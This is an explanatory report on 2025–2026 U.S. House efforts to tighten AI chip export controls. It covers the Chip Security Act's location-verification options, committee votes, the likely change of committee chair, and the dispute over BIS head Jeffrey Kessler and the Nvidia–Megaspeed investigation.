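The Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, addresses diversion, in which an exported product reaches a buyer or country not allowed to receive it. Rep. Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025 with cosponsors including Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Huizenga argued in his office's *UNANIMOUS* that smuggling networks and front companies were getting around existing controls. The committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026.

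The original text, the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. The version Huizenga offered to the defence bill in June, another *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives Commerce a year and a choice of methods. Inspectors could count the chips at the buyer's site, a trusted American company that controls the chips could attest that all were accounted for, or the chips could answer a signal, or "ping", from a server whose location is known.

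The ping method relies on the limited speed of signals. They travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fibre-optic cable, so if a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the ping, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away and therefore not in China. The method can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a slow reply does not by itself show that someone has smuggled the chip, because a congested network can also cause the delay.

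Under the June text, Commerce's final rule could, but need not, require companies to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, after they have had reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault. Reports could also cover signs of tampering, such as attempts to fake a location. Commerce could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and user, and demand this information from anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing the chips. The tracking requirements would apply to designers such as Nvidia, not to the factories that make chips for them, and would not cover chips inside the United States.

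Tracking could expose customers' confidential information, create a weakness for hackers to exploit or reduce a chip's performance. It could also make foreign buyers fear that Washington might switch their chips off. The June text addresses these concerns in several ways:

- It does not direct Commerce to require a "kill switch", which disables a chip on command, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. Nor does it direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips for location checks.
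- It tells Commerce to allow for foreign privacy laws and, in any later enhancements, to give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks.
- It lets Commerce waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage, after 30 days' notice to Congress.

The text offers limited protection against kill switches. It does not order the Commerce Department to require them, but it leaves the department's other powers intact, so a wary foreign customer would still have to trust future administrations not to require them.

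Huizenga defended the bill as "scaling up best security practices" and said it had benefited from industry feedback and technical help from the administration. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Moolenaar added that the bill carried out the location checks recommended in Trump's AI Action Plan. Mast argued that if the United States exports advanced chips, it needs to know that the Chinese military does not get them.

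### How Meeks voted, and why

The MATCH Act was one of 22 bills the committee approved on 22 April, nearly all of them on export controls. The committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) gives vote totals without members' names.

| Bill | Lead sponsor | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act (January) | Mast, Republican | 42–2, one present |
| Chip Security Act (March) | Huizenga, Republican | 42–0 |
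| MATCH Act (April) | Baumgartner, Republican | 36–8 |
| 90-day limit on licence decisions (April) | Meeks, Democrat | 44–0 |
| More BIS officers abroad (April) | Kamlager-Dove, Democrat | 41–3 |
| Other departments may propose export rules (April) | Baird, Republican | 25–19 |

Meeks supported the AI OVERWATCH Act for the delay and congressional review it would provide, but he wanted a ban. "I wish the bill before us today directly prohibited the sale of H200s," he said, according to Roll Call. Nobody opposed the Chip Security Act, though the committee's announcement quotes only Republicans on it.

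Meeks's position on the MATCH Act is less clear. He had asked for much the same policy in February, but the vote totals do not show whether he was among the eight who voted no. After the markup, he complained that the committee had not consulted enough experts and companies before approving some technically complex bills. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Passage of Democratic Export Control Bills*, he said Congress "should not be legislating sweeping or overly detailed technological requirements". That description fits the MATCH Act, though he did not name it.

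Meeks introduced a bill with Darrell Issa, the committee's Republican vice chair, to speed up licensing at BIS. The Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) called the bureau's backlog "historic." Meeks argued that the delays cost American companies sales and let foreign competitors take their place. He also backed Kamlager-Dove's bill to raise the number of BIS export control officers abroad to at least 30. The bureau had only 11 worldwide, according to the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove's *Kamlager-Dove, Huizenga, Meeks, Shreve Celebrate Committee Passage*. Meeks wants to ban a few dangerous sales outright and have BIS decide quickly on the rest.

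### Where Mast and Meeks part

Meeks said the April markup illustrated "the Trump administration's utter failure to properly administer export controls". Shortly before it, Mast and Intelligence Committee chairman Rick Crawford had said they "look forward to working with President Trump and industry". Mast was asking Congress to strengthen the controls, but he did not blame the president for their weaknesses. The same difference had appeared in January, when Republicans voted to restrict H200 sales but rejected a Democratic statement that such sales endangered national security.

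They also disagreed about who should testify. Meeks said the committee should have heard publicly from officials, including BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler, before voting in April. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the State Department and the Energy Department had briefed members in a classified session before the chairmen issued their statement, which the House Intelligence Committee published. The agencies listed did not include Commerce, which would have to carry out most of the bills. Kessler appeared before the full committee on 14 July, nearly three months after the votes.

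Mast and Meeks disagreed more deeply over foreign aid. Meeks opposed Mast's 2025 State Department package because it would write USAID's closure into law, and Congress left the bill on new foreign aid posts out of that year's defence law.

Tyler Stapleton of FDD Action said Mast had failed "to reach any bipartisan agreement" on reauthorizing the department, according to The Jewish Press' *Likely Chair of House Foreign Affairs if Democrats Gain Control Pro-Israel* (2026). Mast had reached no such agreement on the whole package, but the committee had passed three of its bills unanimously.

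Cooperation on chips did not settle these disputes, though the parties agreed on many smaller matters. On the day of the Chip Security Act vote, the committee also voted 45–0 to renew a religious freedom commission and 36–10 for a bill to give local groups a larger role in foreign aid (Congress Docket, *Various Measures*, 2026). The chip work probably did not produce this agreement, because the unanimous State Department votes came months before it.

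### The November election and the next chair

Democrats won the House in the elections of 3 November 2026, four years after losing it (CBS News, *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years*, 2026). They also won the Senate, according to the Associated Press story in MPR News, *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026). Mast kept his seat, beating the Democrat James Martin, according to an Associated Press projection reported in *Republican Brian Mast wins reelection in Florida's 21st Congressional District* (Romano and Garcia, 2026).

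Mast will lose the chair when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and Meeks is the likely successor. A Democratic steering committee recommends a chair, and the party's House members then vote. The political scientist David Luchins told the Jewish news service JNS before the election that Democrats follow seniority "more strictly" than Republicans, who had passed over three longer-serving members to choose Mast. Stapleton called Meeks's selection almost certain, but it had not been confirmed as of 4 December 2026.

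Meeks has promised closer scrutiny of the administration. On 1 December, after committee members and staff had privately interviewed Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, Meeks called the interview "just the start of Congress engaging in long-overdue oversight". In the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), he asked why officials had not rejected applications to sell H200s or adopted new rules against smuggling. He expected Nvidia's sales to China to face more questions in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026).

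Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, went further and pledged that Democrats would block sales of high-end chips to China, a pledge the World Socialist Web Site criticized in *Invoking “national security,” Hakeem Jeffries pledges Democrats will block sales* (2026). A ban would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) suggested in late November that a bill tightening export controls might attract that many Republican votes.

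Meeks also favours talking to Beijing, and in September he helped lead a group of Democrats calling for diplomacy with China on AI, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). As chairman he could schedule a markup of his own bill banning H200 sales, which the committee never marked up under Mast. Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress begins, so he would also decide which of the April measures the committee takes up again.

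## The conflict with the Commerce Department and Jeffrey Kessler

Most of the export-control bills that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in 2026 depend on the Commerce Department to carry them out. In 2025, the committee's Republicans treated BIS, the department's export-control bureau, mainly as an underfunded ally. BIS then licensed large sales of AI chips to China, and its investigation of an Nvidia customer called Megaspeed became a public scandal. By December 2026, Mast was accusing the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, of helping Nvidia get around the controls.

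### Kessler's first year

The Senate confirmed Kessler in March 2025, according to the political news service Legis1. The administration cut $20 million from the bureau's budget that month, then asked Congress in May for a large increase, as Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reported. At the June hearing before Bill Huizenga's subcommittee, Kessler said the money would help pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, supported the increase but warned that controls alone would not win the AI race, according to Axios, and noted that the administration wanted to cut research funding.

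Congress appears to have provided much less than the $303 million requested. According to Legis1, Kessler sought a $215 million increase in July 2026, to a total of $450 million, which implies that BIS had about $235 million that year.

Mast and the bureau still wanted much the same things in 2025. That September he proposed writing into statute the bureau's new rule on companies at least half owned by listed firms. His proposal would have made the rule permanent, but the administration then suspended it for a year under a trade truce with Beijing. Legis1 gave the end of the suspension as 9 November 2026, which means the rule had been in force for about six weeks when the suspension began in November 2025.

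Congress also required more information about export licences. On 19 August 2025 Trump signed H.R. 1316, which amends the Export Control Reform Act to require an annual report on licence applications (White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 1316 Signed into Law* (2025)). Its sponsors were Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. Jackson said the report would show Congress the applicant, recipient and decision in each case, according to WorldECR's *US law grants Congressional oversight of export licence applications* (2025).

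However, the report covers buyers in China and certain other countries only if they are on the Entity List or a separate list of military end users, according to DLA Piper's *President Trump signs the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency* (2025). Buyers that are only on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies are not covered.

### The July 2026 hearing

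By the time Kessler appeared before the full committee on 14 July 2026, members of both parties were criticizing the bureau's decisions. In his prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), Kessler said that his enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". He asked for money to increase that staff from 299 to 669. Members also complained about slow licensing, according to Govly's summary of the hearing, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). The committee had already voted unanimously in April for a 90-day limit on licence decisions.

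The sharpest exchange concerned Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On 31 May the bureau had issued guidance on a loophole that may have let Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China get the chips despite the ban. Huizenga asked why the guidance let the companies keep chips they got "through either smuggling or other loopholes". Kessler answered that a company without a licence should report its own violation. This did not answer Huizenga's question, because a company can report a violation and still have the chips. "That is just a frickin' circle that you talk in," Huizenga said, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters.

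Gregory Meeks criticized BIS for not having added a Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, which he said was the longest gap in more than a decade. He blamed Trump for turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" with China. Reuters had reported in June, citing two unnamed people, that Commerce was holding back listings of more than 100 companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. If that report is right, the freeze was administration policy, and replacing Kessler would not have ended it.

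Kessler also said that "very few" H200 chips had reached China. That February his enforcement chief, David Peters, had told the committee that Nvidia had not sold any there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). But BIS had approved more sales than had shipped. Legis1 put the value of approved H200 licences at roughly $10 billion by July. Kessler told the committee that Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of the applications and their status.

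### The licence disclosure of 19 November

Four months later, Mast published export licence information on AI chips from Nvidia and AMD. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The committee called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act.

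BIS had therefore approved about a quarter of the chips requested. The committee's announcement gives no figure for refusals, so some of the remaining requests may still have been pending. Approved chips were not necessarily delivered, and Nvidia later stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

The approvals were still large relative to China's own production. At the June 2025 hearing, Kessler had estimated that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). BIS had approved more than four times that number. The comparison is rough, since the chips differ in power and Huawei's output may have grown, but it suggests that the licences could have added substantially to China's supply.

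The Pentagon's listing of Alibaba and Tencent did not by itself bar BIS from approving the sales. Under the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, Chinese customers must show adequate security procedures and may not use the chips for military purposes, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. BIS was thus relying on these conditions to keep the chips from China's military, even when the Pentagon had tied the buyer to it.

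Mast's legal authority to publish the information is less certain. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act protects licence applications from public release unless the commerce secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. Commerce must provide licence information to the chairman or ranking member of a committee with jurisdiction if they request it. But neither the committee nor any member may disclose information submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

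A chairman can therefore obtain confidential licence data on his own, but the committee must decide whether to publish it. In its announcement, the committee said Mast had exercised "his authorities" under the act and did not mention a committee decision. If there was none, Mast went beyond what the clause allows. He could argue that totals such as 3.4 million reveal nothing confidential about any one company, but that argument would not cover the names of approved buyers. He would probably have won a vote, given the committee's near-unanimous support for his chip-sales bill.

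### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. Its former chief executive, Alice Huang, had an undisclosed relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to whom she is not related. The relationship matters because American investigators were examining Megaspeed while she ran it and was in touch with the head of its chip supplier. In *Top Republican alleges larger Nvidia China scandal*, Caputo and Curi (2026) described her as a suspected spy.

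The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued the main official account, a joint statement, on 16 November 2026. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, described his own part to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which published its version in *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reported a more serious claim, that investigators had to clear contact with Nvidia through Kessler after Teter called him. Commerce has not said who gave that order.

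| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation of Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Joint statement; Teter gave October for his order to block sales |
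| 2025 | Teter asks Kessler and then BIS enforcement officials about the case | Teter's interview, as summarized by the House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| 2025 | Investigators have to clear contact with Nvidia through Kessler | YAC News; not in the joint statement |
| Late 2025 | The Justice Department takes over the case | Joint statement for the transfer; Caputo and Curi for the date |

The discrepancy between the June and October dates matters because Megaspeed might have kept receiving chips for four months after BIS inspected it. Nvidia may have put the company on its "no sell" list in June and ordered a wider block in October, but neither account describes two steps. Teter also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that build and distribute its products in Southeast Asia about a later block on companies linked to Alice Huang, in which case the block would have had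 little effect.

Teter's approach to Kessler may not have been improper. According to the committee's summary, Teter had learned by email that Jensen Huang and two other Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss a Singaporean investigation of her. He understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on", and he raised the "strange issue" with Kessler. By this account, Kessler only referred him to the enforcement officials, who protected the case by replying that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation.

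The reported order to clear contact with Nvidia through Kessler would be harder to defend. Nvidia held the sales records that investigators needed, so they would have required a political appointee's approval to contact their main source of evidence. An agency might do this to keep its dealings with a large company consistent, but the timing, soon after a call from Nvidia's lawyer, would still need an explanation.

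The transfer to the Justice Department is consistent with either view of Kessler. Justice normally leads criminal cases, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that Commerce paused its inquiry at Justice's request. The same outlet found no reported charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed as of 11 November 2026.

On 12 November, Mast and fellow committee chairmen John Moolenaar and Rick Crawford wrote to Huang, Teter and Kessler asking them to appear, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). Four days later, Commerce and Justice issued their joint statement, saying they wanted to correct inaccurate reports. They credited the case to "the excellent work of the Department of Commerce" but did not mention Teter's contact with Kessler. On 17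 November, the chairmen announced that Huang and Teter had agreed to voluntary interviews, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026).

### The interviews with Huang and Teter

Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. It was his first appearance before lawmakers since he lost and regained his job as chief executive that autumn, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO* (2026). Mast and Moolenaar released the 253-page transcript three days later. By their count, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times.

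The subjects Huang could not recall are more telling than the count, which proves little because careful witnesses often answer this way. He could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He said Teter was responsible for export compliance. Huang moved away from his 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and no longer denied that smuggling had occurred.

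The committee's main security concern was access to Nvidia's secrets. Its first summary said that Alice Huang had unmonitored access in China, at least once, to a phone and computer holding sensitive company information. Three days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) more cautiously described this as access she "could have had". An opportunity to read the devices is a security lapse but not evidence that she took anything. Jensen Huang did not recall whether he held an active security clearance or had reported the relationship to the government.

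Mast drew attention to two other relationships. Huang testified that he did not know Kang Wei, a Chinese investor alleged to be Alice Huang's husband, but Caputo and Curi reported that Kang had met Huang in the 2010s and introduced him to Alice Huang. Kang heads a computing project with ties to Tencent. Mast also named Wang Jian, a friend of Huang's who founded Alibaba's cloud business and directs a laboratory that Mast said had worked with China's military. These ties raise questions about Huang's judgment, but they are not evidence that Nvidia broke export law.

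Teter was interviewed the next day. According to the committee's summary, Kessler had sent him draft national security conditions for H200 sales around early 2026. Teter shared them with Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps with Tencent and Baidu, all large Chinese technology companies. The companies suggested edits, and Teter combined their views into one position, which he presented at Kessler's request on a call with several government agencies.

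The committee put this under the heading "Chinese Military Companies Helped Write U.S. National Security Conditions". The summary does not fully support that heading. It contains no example of an edit that BIS accepted, and ByteDance, one of the two companies Teter named with certainty, is not among those the committee identified as military companies in its licence disclosure. Kessler had still let the company that stood to profit from the sales speak for the buyers whose conduct the conditions were meant to control.

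Teter also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, as go-betweens for H200 sales. Press reports had described both as Chinese front companies. When members asked about reports that the firms might be fronts for smuggling, Teter questioned whether it mattered if chips were diverted within China. Such diversion would matter a great deal under the January rule, because a chip could move from an approved company to a military laboratory without leaving the country.

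Teter was not a neutral witness. He ran the compliance work the committee was criticizing, and said he had "personal feelings" about Huang's reinstatement, partly because he believed Huang had withheld information from him. But his account of the H200 conditions exposed his own role as well as Kessler's, which makes it more credible.

### The charge that Kessler "outsourced" oversight

After Teter's interview, Mast told Caputo and Curi that Kessler had "outsourced" his oversight duties to Nvidia. He also said Kessler "did everything that he could" to help the company evade export controls and had ignored reports of smuggling. "I think he's the one that's guilty in all of this," Mast said. He did not make the same accusation against Kessler's superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying the two of them had not had much "back and forth".

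Commerce replied that Kessler had made export controls "stronger than ever before", and pointed to penalties that rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The increase is real, but it does not rebut the charge that the bureau was too close to Nvidia, since a bureau can favor one company while punishing others heavily. In his July testimony, Kessler highlighted three large cases: a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, a $95 million penalty on Cadence over design software, and $36 million in penalties in a case involving Bosch. He described none of them as involving AI chips.

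The department's criminal cases are a better defence. According to the joint statement, prosecutors under Trump had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling worth billions of dollars. Investigators also asked for Nvidia's records and inspected Megaspeed within a few months of Kessler's arrival. This record is hard to reconcile with Mast's claim that Kessler ignored smuggling.

The word "outsourced" is better supported, at least for the H200 conditions. If Teter's account is accurate, Kessler asked Nvidia to gather and present the Chinese buyers' views, although BIS could have approached the buyers itself. The conditions were supposed to protect national security from the companies being consulted, which makes this different from the consultation regulators often have with companies they regulate. Evidence that BIS rejected the Chinese edits would weaken the charge considerably.

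Mast's focus on Kessler also leaves out the people above him. Trump decided to allow H200 sales, and Kessler's bureau had to set the terms for licensing them. By presenting the problem as one official's conduct, Mast could attack the bureau but not the president's policy.

### Pressure on Lutnick

Other members of the administration did blame the department as a whole. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, State and Defense had for months favoured putting Megaspeed on an export-control list, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Lotz's *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (2026) quotes him as saying "Commerce has the pen", meaning that the decision was Commerce's to make. The criminal case may explain part of the delay, since a public listing can alert suspects, but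 Bessent told reporters to ask Commerce about its "internal processes".

Democrats have also focused on the government's role. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren said the main questions were how Huang had put profits ahead of national security and "why our government let him do that", according to the transcript Hendrix published. Meeks can pursue this in the House without Mast's help, because he can request licence records himself.

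Some Senate Republicans were also ready to look beyond Kessler to Lutnick, who had agreed in mid-November to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December. On 1 December John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the committee, said that Lutnick had backed out and that he would vote for a subpoena, according to Hanson (2026), in *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*. Kennedy said there was "an appearance" that Commerce was not enforcing the controls, but gave no specific evidence that it had knowingly let chips reach China. After the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also threatened a subpoena, the White House said that Lutnick would testify, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Lutnick will testify after Tim Scott’s subpoena threat, White House says*.

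As of 5 December 2026, Lutnick had not done so. When Mast and Moolenaar released Huang's transcript on 4 December, they accused him of "willful blindness" to his role in national security and called on Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year.
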